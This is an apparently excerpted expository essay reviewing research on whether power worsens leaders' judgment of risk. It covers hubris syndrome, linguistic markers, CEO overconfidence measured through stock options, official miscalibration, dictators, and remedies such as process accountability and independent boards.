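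This matters because a leader's arrogance may predate the office. Selten argues that most affected leaders must have functioned well earlier, since it is hard to win elections or build a brilliant career while showing contempt for others. But an ambitious person may hide his contempt for as long as he needs other people's support. When he stops hiding it, his colleagues would think his personality had changed. The theory that power frees people to act on existing traits would predict this pattern.

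Owen accepts part of this objection. He says that people who acquire the syndrome often had hubristic traits long before they led anything, but he claims that power makes those traits much worse. According to *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026), a review of a recent collection of essays, the psychologists Ana Guinote and Kyoo Hwa Kim hold a similar view, that people's dispositions help them gain power and their positions then inflate their sense of superiority.

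Owen makes modest claims about the diagnosis. He welcomed Russell's criticism and admitted that he has too little psychiatric experience. He says that a syndrome is only a collection of symptoms that occur together more often than apart, and that other doctors can decide whether this one is a disorder or an occupational hazard of leadership. But even to show that the signs occur together, researchers would have to rate many leaders on every sign, including leaders who seem ordinary. A handful of striking biographies cannot establish this. Owen told The Conversation, in *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, that post-traumatic stress disorder took 20 years to gain acceptance and that hubris syndrome might take as long.

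### Can researchers hear hubris in a leader's speech?

Changes in a leader's language could be evidence that relies less on a biographer's opinion. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2014) reasoned that four of the 14 signs, including use of the royal "we", should affect a speaker's choice of words. They compared Thatcher's and Blair's parliamentary speeches with Major's. Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" in periods when they also showed other signs of hubris, and Thatcher's ratio peaked in a year she won re-election.

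The study cannot independently confirm the diagnosis, because Garrard and colleagues treated Thatcher and Blair as cases of the syndrome and Major as the comparison. Owen was also a co-author. With only three prime ministers, any difference in their style or circumstances could produce the result. For example, a prime minister seeking re-election has good reason to talk about what "we" in the government have done.

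*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) extended the method to 454 short parliamentary replies and interventions by four Hungarian prime ministers between 1998 and 2018. The researchers chose remarks that speechwriters were unlikely to have prepared. They counted verb endings as well as pronouns, because Hungarian speakers often drop the pronoun and show the subject through the verb's ending.

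| Prime minister | Term | "We" as a share of "I" and "we" | Same share in verb endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán | 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy | 2002–2004 | 31% | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai | 2009–2010 | 38% | 36% |
| Viktor Orbán | 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán | 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |

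Both men who served more than one term used "we" more in their second, which the researchers interpret as a sign of growing hubris. They had expected Orbán to stand out after 2010, when he gained a two-thirds majority in parliament, but they could not distinguish his second term from Gyurcsány's by pronoun use. They suggest that long tenure, like exceptional power, may increase hubris.

The evidence for that is weak. Gyurcsány's first-term figure comes from 26 pronouns, only six of which were "we". Orbán spent eight years out of office between his first and second terms, and many things other than the experience of power could have changed how he spoke. As Magyari and colleagues acknowledge, people of high status generally use "we" more, and politicians also use it to bond with their audience. The pronoun counts also don't measure how well a prime minister judged risks.

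*Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris* (Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith, 2022) applied machine learning to chief executives' speech. Selten takes the results as a sign that algorithms can tell hubristic speech from other speech. But such an algorithm learns from examples that people have labelled. If those people mistake a confident style for hubris, the algorithm will reproduce their mistake.

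Even a fairly accurate test would wrongly flag many leaders if hubris is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 chief executives are hubristic, and a test detects eight of them but also flags 20% of the other 90. Of the 26 people flagged, 18 would not be hubristic. A positive result might give a board good reason to look more closely at its chief executive's decisions, but not to dismiss him. *Hubris and leadership* (Nordberg, Homberg and Zeitoun, 2025) says that attempts to define and measure hubris have had "only partial success".

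### Diagnosis from a distance

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* published a survey in which many psychiatrists called the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater psychologically unfit, although they had not examined him. He sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which forbids members to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

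The rule does not bind Owen or other people outside the association, but the reasons for it apply to them too. An observer who tried to explain Kennedy's conduct in 1961 from public information would not have known about his illness or his drugs. Political opponents may also be tempted to call a decision they dislike a symptom. *Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) shows, with recent American presidents, that speculation of this kind remains common.

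Some psychiatrists think that silence can also do harm, because a leader with impaired judgment can hurt millions of people. Selten hopes that recognising the syndrome would encourage people to discuss whether particular leaders meet the criteria, and would support preventive measures such as term limits, but he names no living person, to avoid being sued for libel. Owen and Davidson did name living politicians, though they also warned against spreading labels prematurely. In the collection that *Hubris, ancient and modern* reviews, Dennis Tourish objects that writers on business have focused too much on leaders' pathologies and too little on how organisations encourage hubris.

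Investigators can assess a leader's documented conduct without a diagnosis. They can establish how long she has held power, who could overrule her, what her advisers warned her about and whether she changed her plans in response. They can compare her stated confidence with the evidence she had at the time, whatever happened afterwards. If she dismissed three written warnings without having anyone check them, they can criticise that decision and point out that, in experiments, people who felt powerful also took less advice. They would need much more evidence to say that power caused her to dismiss the warnings, and a medical examination to say that she was ill.

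## Do executives and officials judge risk worse as their power grows?

Executives and officials are often too sure of their own judgment, but it is much less clear that they get worse as their power grows. Most researchers have measured overconfidence among people who already hold high positions, without testing the same people before they rose. Some have compared leaders under strong and weak checks, and found that those under weak checks get more extreme results or start more conflicts. Both can happen even if power doesn't change a leader's judgment.

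### What chief executives do with their own money

In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) use the merger of the internet company AOL with Time Warner to show why a famous failure is poor evidence that a leader was overconfident. Commentators praised the fit between the two businesses when AOL announced the deal in 2000, then blamed the deal on hubris after the merged company wrote off $54 billion. The two economists had instead looked for signs of overconfidence in how chief executives handle their own pay.

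Large American companies pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which let them buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, a chief executive can exercise the option and make $40 a share immediately. He cannot sell the option itself, and much of his wealth and his future career already depend on the same company. A cautious person would therefore take the profit fairly early and invest it elsewhere. If he keeps waiting, he may be counting on the shares to keep rising under his leadership.

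In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004), Malmendier and Tate applied this reasoning to data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They used three measures of overconfidence, each covering a different set of chief executives.

| Measure | What the chief executive did | Share classed as overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Longholder | Kept an option until its final year | 85 of 661 (13%) |
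| Holder 67 | At least twice, kept an option past its fifth year although the shares had risen more than 67% above the fixed price | 58 of 113 (51%) |
| Net Buyer | Bought company shares in more years than he sold them, during his first five years in the data | 97 of 158 (61%) |

The shares differ partly because the second and third measures cover only executives who had the chance to qualify. But the measures are also more weakly correlated than they should be if all three detect the same trait. The correlation was 0.25 between Longholder and Holder 67, and only 0.06 between Holder 67 and Net Buyer. We therefore shouldn't use these data to estimate what share of chief executives are overconfident.

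A chief executive might also hold his options because he knows something good about the company that investors don't. If so, he should profit from waiting. Malmendier and Tate compared what executives earned by holding their options with what they would have earned by exercising them in the fifth year and buying a fund that tracked the American stock market. The average late exerciser beat the market only 46% of the time. Critics have suggested other reasons for holding options, such as postponing tax or having found ways to insure against a fall in the share price. These would weaken the link between holding options and overconfidence, but they do not explain why some executives also bought more shares.

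### Investment and takeovers

Malmendier and Tate's theory predicts that overconfident chief executives will want to invest too much. A company should keep investing until the last dollar it spends brings in exactly one dollar. If *R*(*I*) is the return on an investment of *I*, this is where the extra return on one more dollar, *R*′(*I*), equals 1. An overconfident chief executive overestimates returns by a proportion Δ, so he wants to continue until *R*′(*I*) = 1 ÷ (1 + Δ), which is less than 1.

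Suppose an investment of *I* million dollars returns 20√*I* million. Profit is highest at an investment of $100 million, which returns $200 million. A chief executive who overestimates returns by 20% would want to invest $144 million, which actually returns $240 million. The extra $44 million brings in only $40 million.

An overconfident chief executive who wants to invest $144 million will do so if the company has the cash. If it has only $120 million and cannot borrow, he would have to sell new shares to raise the rest. He thinks investors undervalue the company and that the shares would sell for less than they are worth, so he invests less than he would like. A chief executive with accurate beliefs would invest $100 million in both cases. Overconfidence should therefore make a company's investment rise and fall with its cash.

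The data fit this prediction. With the Holder 67 measure, overconfident chief executives invested about 23 cents more of each extra dollar of cash flow than their peers did. The result was almost the same for executives who lost money by holding on to at least one of their options, and so can't have had reliable inside information. With the Longholder measure, the effect was clear only in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares to raise money, where the theory predicts it should be strongest.

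Takeovers are a better test of whether overconfidence does damage. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate studied 394 of the same companies. Chief executives who kept options until the final year made at least one takeover in 16% of their years in the data, compared with 11% for others. Their odds of making a takeover in a given year (the chance that they made one divided by the chance that they didn't) were 1.65 times as high.

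Investors also liked their takeovers less. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90% under these chief executives and 0.12% under the others. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million. Share prices reflect what investors expect rather than how a deal turns out, but an advantage of using them is that investors form their view before anyone knows the result.

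These executives might estimate risk accurately but accept too much of it because they enjoy it. Malmendier and Tate think this unlikely because the same executives preferred to pay for takeovers in cash and often bought companies in other lines of business, and a taste for risk wouldn't explain either choice. The press was also more likely to describe them as confident or optimistic. If Malmendier and Tate are right, these chief executives believed that their deals would benefit shareholders, so paying them in shares would not have made them more careful.

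Malmendier and Tate contrast their approach with the indirect measures of hubris that Hayward and Hambrick used in a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions. Hayward and Hambrick wanted to explain why some buyers paid such high premiums over the target's market price. Buyers paid higher premiums when they had recently done well, when the press had recently praised their chief executive, and when the chief executive scored high on a measure of self-importance. But a successful company can also afford to pay more, and journalists praise the heads of successful companies, so only the last measure points directly to the executive's opinion of himself.

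The premiums rose more steeply with hubris when the chief executive also chaired the board or when many of the directors were company insiders. Such a board is less likely to stop him, so the finding suggests that power lets an overconfident executive act on his beliefs, whether or not it made him overconfident.

### How certain are finance chiefs?

The studies of options and takeovers concern executives who expect too much of themselves. Malmendier and Tate note that their measures do not capture overprecision, or excessive certainty. An executive who underestimated how much the share price could vary would see less value in holding an option, because options pay off most when prices swing widely.

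Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, measured overprecision directly. Over ten years, they collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market's return from senior finance executives. Each executive gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The return fell inside 36% of the ranges, compared with the roughly 80% expected if the executives had been well calibrated.

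An 80% range leaves a 10% chance of a result worse than the range and a 10% chance of a better one. If the misses were evenly divided, the market did worse than the executive's lower limit 32% of the time, rather than the 10% he expected. Someone who made the same error about a dangerous product could give a sensible best estimate and still be unprepared for a severe accident.

*Overconfident CFOs*, a McGraw Hill textbook note on the research, illustrates how narrow the ranges were. The executives' average figure was 14.5%, while the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 percentage points. The note describes the 14.5% as the distance on either side of the forecast, but it makes more sense as the width of the whole range. If returns follow a bell curve with the 42.2-point spread, a range 14.5 points wide would contain the result about 34% of the time, close to the 36% that Ben-David and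 colleagues found. A range extending 14.5 points on either side would contain it about 62% of the time.

The ranges were too narrow even in calmer years, according to McGraw Hill, and not only during the financial crisis, which few people expected. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were uncertain, but not by enough, so their calibration was worst then.

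Nobody controls the stock market, so a belief that they could influence the result can't explain why the executives were so certain. Those who were too certain about the market were also too certain about their own companies' prospects, and their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt. This suggests a general habit of overconfidence that affects company decisions, though companies with ambitious plans may also hire finance chiefs who seldom express doubt.

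The 36% figure alone doesn't show whether power affects judgment of risk, because Ben-David and colleagues did not compare finance chiefs with junior accountants, who might have done equally badly. The studies of takeovers compare some chief executives with others, all of whom have a great deal of power. These studies show what overconfident leaders do, but not how they became overconfident.

### Companies with powerful chief executives

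For evidence about power itself, we need to compare leaders who have more of it with leaders who have less. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira's *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* compares chief executives by how much they could decide without their colleagues' agreement. It counts chief executives as more powerful if they held additional titles, had founded the company, or were the only company insider on the board. Stock returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives.

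A company's results can vary more under a powerful executive even if her judgment is no worse than anyone else's. Suppose three executives each estimate the value of a new product. None of them consistently guesses too high or too low, but each one's errors have a standard deviation of $10 million. If they average their estimates, and their errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to about $5.8 million (10 ÷ √3). If one of them is the chief executive and overrules the other two, it stays at $10 million. She judges as well as her colleagues, but her company will have more great successes and more great failures because nobody's errors offset hers.

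Concentrated power can make disasters far more likely even if it doesn't change how anyone thinks. Suppose that overestimating the product's value by more than $20 million would ruin the company, and that the errors follow a bell curve. The chief executive would make an error that large about 2.3% of the time if she decided alone, compared with about 0.03% for the three executives if they averaged their estimates.

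Investors can protect themselves by holding shares in many companies, so that one chief executive's success offsets another's failure, but people who live near a chemical plant cannot spread their risk this way. For them, a company with good average results and an occasional catastrophe may be much worse than a mediocre but predictable one.

Power may also be a result of variable returns rather than their cause. Founders often lead young companies in fast-changing industries, where results would vary under anyone. Boards may give a chief executive more authority when the business is volatile and needs quick decisions. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Research on takeovers has found less extreme market reactions, both good and bad, when the buyer had a powerful chief executive.

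In Malmendier and Tate's first paper, chief executives who were also president and chairman of the board tied investment more closely to cash, much as overconfident ones did. We would expect this if accumulating titles made people overconfident. But when Malmendier and Tate analysed titles together with option-holding, education and age, they reported that option-holding was still significant and did not report the same for titles. A chief executive's confidence was evidently a better predictor of the company's investment than the number of titles, which fits the earlier finding that positional power explains little of how boldly people act.

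### Are officials better calibrated than the public?

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that the great majority of the national security officials he tested were overconfident. He analysed over 60,000 assessments by about 2,000 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. Assessing threats is a large part of some officials' work, so one might have expected officials to judge uncertainty better than executives do.

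The officials Friedman studied estimated the chances that various statements were true. Some statements were about the present and others about the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. The officials were overconfident whether they were civilian or military, men or women, and American or not, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

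They were especially prone to false positives, giving a high probability to something that is not true. The consequences depend on what an official is asked to judge. A false positive about "the enemy is preparing an attack" is a false alarm, but one about "our defences will hold" leaves people exposed. An organisation that asks its experts whether a system is safe may therefore hear more reassurance than one that asks the same experts, with the same evidence, whether it is dangerous.

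Friedman found that members of the public are overconfident in the same way, so the officials' training and incentives to be accurate had not freed them from a common error. If holding office strongly distorted this kind of judgment, we might expect officials to do noticeably worse than the public. But governments may also hire careful people whom office then makes less careful, which could hide the effect. Friedman also found that a short training session improved the officials' judgments, which would be surprising if years in office had changed their personalities.

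Not all national security officials have much power, however, and many write assessments for someone else to act on. Elected politicians are closer to the people who make the final decision. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and people who were not politicians answered decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors, and on some tasks more so.

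One task concerned sunk costs, money a person has spent and cannot recover. A sensible decision to continue a project depends only on its future costs and benefits, but people often continue because they have already spent so much. Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians and citizens to vote on whether to extend a programme of small loans, and gave different groups different versions of the case. A politician who makes this error could keep funding a dangerous project long after its risks became clear.

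Sheffer and colleagues mention two reasons why politicians might do worse than other people. People with certain personalities may be more likely to seek office, and politicians' working conditions may amplify their errors. Comparing politicians with citizens cannot separate these two effects, but the result is evidence against the idea that elections select people who reason unusually well.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) pooled experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. In a typical experiment, researchers might tell half the participants that a military operation would cause many deaths and measure how much this lowers their support. Kertzer tested whether such information affects elites and citizens to different degrees. Only 19 of the 162 differences he examined (11.7%) were statistically significant after he corrected for the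 number of comparisons. Elites and citizens also had similar views on foreign policy once he adjusted for characteristics such as age and education.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed Kertzer's data and found that the first result held up under many checks. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, particularly in studies of elites, who are hard to recruit. Suppose an experiment includes 100 politicians and 1,000 citizens, and half of each group receives a piece of information. Its effects on politicians and citizens would have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations for the difference to be significant, and many effects in psychology are smaller than that. Kertzer's result makes large and general gaps between leaders and the public unlikely, but modest ones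 could easily be missed.

These experiments also measure how people react to policy information, not what they do to keep their own power. Curtis Bram ran five experiments on how people act to keep power, with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. Politicians and the public again differed little in how willing they were to entrench their own party in power when they had the chance. Politicians in closely contested districts were more willing than others, as were people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, so fear of losing power seems to have mattered more than having it.

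### Leaders whom nobody can remove

The officials in these studies mostly work in democracies, where courts, legislatures and voters limit what they can do. Dictators are a more extreme case. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that dictators differ greatly in how much they must fear the people around them, and that this affects how readily they start military conflicts.

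In some dictatorships, senior party members or officers can punish a leader who makes a disastrous decision. Weeks expects civilian insiders to restrain him more than military officers do, because officers are less sceptical about using force. In what she calls personalist regimes, the leader has gathered so much power that no group at home can effectively hold him to account, so no predictable mechanism restrains him if he wants to go to war.

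This argument does not require any change in the leader's judgment. Suppose a ruler correctly puts his chance of losing a war at 30%, and victory would be worth 10 units to him. If insiders would remove him after a defeat, he would lose 30 units, and the war would have an expected value of −2 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30). If nobody could remove him and he would lose only 5 units, the same war at the same odds would be worth 5.5 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5). Like the leader in the release example, he knows the chance of failure but counts only part of the loss, in this case because he isn't accountable for it.

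An unconstrained ruler may also misjudge the odds, particularly if his advisers are too frightened to tell him that his army is weak. Studies of which countries start conflicts cannot easily separate such misjudgment from indifference to other people's losses, since both would lead to more wars.

Selection is also a serious problem. Leaders who seize personal control of a state have often used violence to do it, and may have been unusually willing to use force all along. A country's circumstances can also affect how its rulers govern and how often it fights. Armies are more likely to take over in countries that face threats to their territory, and when researchers adjusted for such threats, military regimes no longer started more conflicts than others. This finding concerns military rather than personalist rule, but a similar objection could apply to any comparison between types of government.

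### Does success breed overconfidence?

Power often comes with success, and success may lead leaders to overestimate their own ability. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, tested this by tracking individual chief executives' takeovers. On average, the buyer's share price did not change when a chief executive announced her first deal, but it fell when she announced later ones. Chief executives whose earlier deals had done well were more likely to make another, but shareholders still lost money on the later deals.

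Billett and Qian attribute this to the self-serving bias, which Lammers and Burgmer found to be stronger in people who felt powerful. If a chief executive credits her own skill for a first deal that succeeded mostly by luck, she will expect the next deal to succeed too and may pay too much for it. A university news release on Newswise, *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, describes the finding as evidence that overconfident chief executives are "made."

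Luck alone would not produce this pattern. If every deal had an expected effect of zero, and chief executives whose first deals succeeded by chance went on to make more, their later deals would also average zero. But the best targets may come first. A chief executive who buys the most suitable company in her industry has only less suitable ones left, and could do worse each time without becoming any more confident. She may also have gained more power over her board, so that directors who would have blocked a poor deal in her first year let it through in her sixth. Her results could then decline even if her judgment stayed the same.

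In *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, Petmezas and Doukas also found evidence that managers become overconfident by crediting themselves for earlier success. But one of their two measures of overconfidence was whether a manager had made many acquisitions. If later deals do worse because the good targets have gone, this measure will make frequent buyers look overconfident even when they are not. Their other measure, managers' dealings in their own companies' shares, does not have this problem.

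Long periods of general prosperity might have a similar effect. In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate report that the Longholder measure classed about 20% of chief executives as overconfident in data from 1980 to 1994, and about 40% in later data. They suggest that years of rising share prices may have made executives overconfident. They also offer another explanation, that companies granted far more options from the mid-1990s onwards, giving executives more chances to hold one too long.

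Other evidence suggests that overconfidence is a fairly stable trait. In their first paper, Malmendier and Tate found that most chief executives either repeatedly held valuable options or repeatedly exercised them early. If so, boards might be choosing people who are already overconfident, a possibility Malmendier and Tate acknowledge. Their paper on takeovers gives two examples of chief executives who did change. The head of the video rental company Blockbuster made four acquisitions in the three years before he began to hold his options late, and three in the five years afterwards. The head of May Department Stores made two in the seven years before and three in roughly the next nine. Neither clearly became more acquisitive after he began to hold his options late, but two cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

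Finance chiefs seem to learn from being wrong. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) analysed 14,800 forecasts of the market's return from 12 years and tracked the executives who had made more than one. The ranges they gave were far too narrow, though the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. When the return fell outside an executive's range, that executive gave a considerably wider range the next time.

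This is more encouraging than the research on takeovers, but a stock market forecast is unusually easy to learn from. The result is a single number, known within a year, and an executive can't take credit for it or blame a subordinate. A chief executive whose takeover disappoints can blame the economy, the previous management or the people who carried out the plan.

None of these studies measured people before they gained power, so they cannot show whether power changed their judgment. Malmendier and Tate sampled sitting chief executives, Boutros and colleagues tracked people who were already finance chiefs, and Friedman tested serving officials.

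Suppose researchers ask ambitious managers every year for ranges that they are 80% sure contain the right answer. At first, the ranges contain it 45% of the time, both for managers who later win promotion and for those who narrowly miss it. If the figure then fell to 35% for the promoted managers and stayed at 45% for the others, promotion would be the likely cause. If it rose to 55% for those who missed out, the result would be harder to interpret, because disappointment might have made them more cautious, and the gap between the groups would then partly measure the effect of losing.

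### When boldness pays

Overconfidence can have benefits, and boards may have good reasons to choose people who are prone to it. Malmendier and Tate suggest that it can offset excessive caution, encourage people to start businesses, make a company's threats to its competitors more believable and attract employees who share the leader's outlook. They do not think it helps with takeovers, but *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident chief executives can do better than others during waves of acquisitions.

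The case for boldness is strongest in innovation. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* argues that overconfidence can be desirable when a company has valuable but risky investments to make in new technologies or products. The paper also notes that chief executives tend to be more optimistic and less risk-averse than the general population.

Overconfidence can help innovation by offsetting executives' excessive caution. For example, a research project with a 40% chance of earning $100 million and a 60% chance of losing $40 million would earn $16 million on average, so shareholders with stakes in many companies would want it to go ahead. A chief executive with accurate beliefs might still refuse, because he could lose his job if it failed. One who wrongly puts the chance of success at 60% is more likely to approve it, which benefits shareholders on average.

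The same mistake loses money when the project is bad. If the true chance of success were 25%, the project would lose $5 million on average, but a chief executive who overestimated the chance by 20 percentage points would expect it to make $23 million. Overconfidence therefore pays only where companies have many good but risky projects that cautious managers would turn down. This may be why people value it more in new industries than in mature ones.

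The calculation also changes when other people bear some of the losses. Suppose the first project, with its 40% chance of success, also did $50 million of damage to people outside the company if it failed. Society would lose $14 million on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 90). If the company did not have to pay for that damage, shareholders would still expect to gain $16 million, and the chief executive who approved the project would look like a successful innovator to anyone who judged him by the company's returns.

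## What has been shown to correct a powerful person's judgment?

Two remedies have fairly good evidence behind them. People tend to think more carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision to someone whose opinion they don't know. Overconfident chief executives also invested less and took fewer risks after reforms made American boards more independent. But the evidence on explanations comes mainly from laboratory studies, and the board research doesn't show whether the chief executives changed their minds or simply met more resistance. Many people also recommend term limits and trusted advisers, but the support for these is little more than examples.

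### When accountability helps

Accountability often fails to improve a leader's judgment, even though someone who expects questions has a reason to look for the weak points in her own argument first. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

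Having to explain a decision helps only if people know before they decide that they will have to do so. They must also respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

Suppose a chief executive has to explain to her directors whether she will release a product. If she knows that they want a release, or that they fear a scandal and would prefer a delay, the easiest course is to give them the arguments they hope to hear. She has to think hard about both sides only when she can't predict their objections. And if she has already announced a launch date, she will probably spend her preparation finding reasons to keep it.

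Powerful leaders often fail to meet these conditions. A chief executive who chose her own directors usually knows what they think. If she despises advice, she will not respect them. She may also have promised investors a product long before anyone asks about its risks.

Accountability can also change what people say without changing what they think. A National Academies passage on intelligence analysts lists ways their audiences might differ, such as whether an audience tolerates dissent and whether analysts already know its views. Each difference could affect what analysts say publicly or how they reason privately. A leader who expects cautious questions may similarly talk more about safety while keeping the same estimate of the danger. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call accountability "more mantra than panacea" in their discussion of its redesign in American intelligence after the attacks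 of 11 September 2001.

There is some evidence of this problem among working professionals. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Students in a laboratory rarely have a boss or a client to please, so experiments on them may make accountability look more effective than it is.

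### Should leaders answer for their methods or their results?

A leader can be held accountable for how she makes a decision or for how it turns out. Judging her by the outcome works badly when the harm is rare. In the release example, most leaders who wrongly went ahead would not see a failure, and a board that looked only at results would praise their decision.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments comparing people who had to explain their methods with people who answered for results. Those who had to explain their methods were less likely to keep funding a failing project because of what they had already spent, searched for information more thoroughly, and gave probabilities that matched the facts more closely. One proposed reason is that people who answer for results feel more stress and think more rigidly, while people who answer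 for their methods know they are safe if they use sound ones.

Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau tested both kinds of accountability on people with power, in a 2013 paper that Big Think describes. They told 104 students that they would work in groups of six, some in charge of their group and others working with the rest. While they waited, each student decided how much of their teammates' money to invest, at €5 per teammate. The investment was equally likely to double or be lost entirely. The student's own €5 was safe, and they would receive 20% of any profit as a fee.

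If the fee came out of the teammates' profit, each euro invested gave them an even chance of gaining 80 cents or losing a whole euro:

0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 1.00 = −0.10

They would therefore lose 10 cents per euro on average, and the student who invested it would gain 10 cents. Her position resembles that of a leader who profits from a risky release while other people bear most of the damage.

Students in charge invested an average of €14.62 when they expected to answer for the result, and €5.08 when they expected to explain to their teammates how they had decided. On the same assumption about the fee, the teammates' average loss would fall from about €1.46 to €0.51. Being in charge also made students invest more, but the kind of accountability had a much larger effect. Pitesa and Thau found a similar pattern in an online experiment in which 63 lawyers said whether they would recommend a risky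 investment.

Few other experiments test a remedy for leaders who know the odds but give too little weight to other people's losses. The students knew the exact odds, so better forecasting can't explain the difference. But if the researchers divided the 104 students evenly, each combination of power and accountability had only about 26 people, and an effect this large needs independent replication. The students had to explain themselves to the people whose money they were risking. A chief executive usually answers to directors and investors, who may want her to take the risk because they share in the gains.

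Patil and her co-authors give two more reasons to doubt that the laboratory results apply to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred, so they had to find the most defensible one themselves. Organisations usually have established procedures, and a leader can protect herself by following them even if they are inadequate. If a company's safety checklist leaves out a danger, a leader accountable only for completing the checklist has no reason to look for that danger.

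The other doubt is that some of the benefit may have come from how respectfully the experimenters treated people. They often interviewed participants about their methods, which may have made those participants feel valued, while participants who answered for results sometimes received only a payment for accuracy. Patil and colleagues point out that even a slight change of wording, from asking people to explain a conclusion to requiring them to, can turn a polite request into a demand.

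Answering for results also has advantages. In one experiment, it harmed performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to weigh many features together. It may also push people to look for better methods when the usual ones are poor. Most organisations combine the two kinds of accountability.

### Asking leaders to consider other people's perspectives

*Power isn't enough* (Columbia Business School, 2014) describes three experiments in which Adam Galinsky and four colleagues tested whether powerful people behave better when they think about how a situation looks to others. In two of them, participants recalled having high or low power and then had to handle a layoff. In one of these two, all the participants were executive MBA students, so many had probably managed people. Participants who felt powerful and had also been prompted to consider others treated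 the employees more candidly and respectfully than the rest.

One of the prompts was that participants would have to explain to others how they had delivered the bad news. That is a form of accountability, so expecting to explain themselves may have affected the result as much as any effort to see the employees' side.

The third experiment gave people power through a role instead of a memory. Each pair of a boss and an employee had to solve a problem that required information from both. The researchers asked half the participants to consider their partner's point of view first. Pairs in which the boss did so were better at finding the best solution.

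This suggests that the instruction could help a leader whose subordinates know something she doesn't, but none of the experiments measured risk judgment. The bosses also had their partners in front of them and could correct a wrong guess by asking. A leader who imagines how strangers would feel about a danger cannot check her answer this way, so asking them, or people who represent them, would be more reliable.

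### Boards that can say no

The best evidence from real organisations concerns company boards. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a fully independent audit committee and a majority of independent directors. Independent directors do not work for the company or have close ties to its management, so the chief executive has less control over them.

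Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used these reforms as a natural experiment. Like Malmendier and Tate, they measured chief executives' confidence mainly by the value they left in unexercised stock options. They tested whether the gap in investment between more and less confident chief executives narrowed after 2002. If a weak economy had reduced investment equally at every company, the gap would have stayed the same.

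*Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, an earlier version of the paper, covers about 22,000 company-years between 1992 and 2012. Before the reforms, more confident chief executives invested considerably more than others in the same industry. Afterwards, the extra investment associated with confidence was 74% smaller, or 63% smaller when the researchers compared each company with its own record. At companies with confident chief executives, share prices also became less volatile, and earnings and market value improved. Boards therefore seem to have stopped bad investments more often than good ones.

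This kind of comparison can mislead if something else affected confident chief executives differently from other chief executives at the same time. Technology shares boomed in the late 1990s and then crashed. Many of the chief executives with very valuable options before 2002 may have led companies that boomed, and these companies would have cut investment after the crash even without a new law.

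The researchers addressed this by looking separately at companies that had met the requirements before 2002. If the reforms were responsible, confident chief executives at those companies should not have changed, and for most outcomes the researchers detected no change. But only about 7,500 company-years had the board data this check needed, and a smaller sample makes real changes easier to miss. Company-specific risk did fall at these companies. The reforms probably explain part of the change, but perhaps not all of it.

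The results for takeovers are also mixed. Takeovers by confident chief executives did better in the long run after the reforms, but investors' immediate reactions to the deals did not clearly improve. Such reactions were Malmendier and Tate's main evidence that overconfident chief executives make bad deals.

Kolasinski and Li (2013), in *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?*, studied takeovers using a different measure of overconfidence. They looked for chief executives who were about to buy their own company's shares and lose money relative to companies of similar size, because these executives had evidently overvalued the shares. They compared them with chief executives who bought shares and made money, whose confidence seemed justified.

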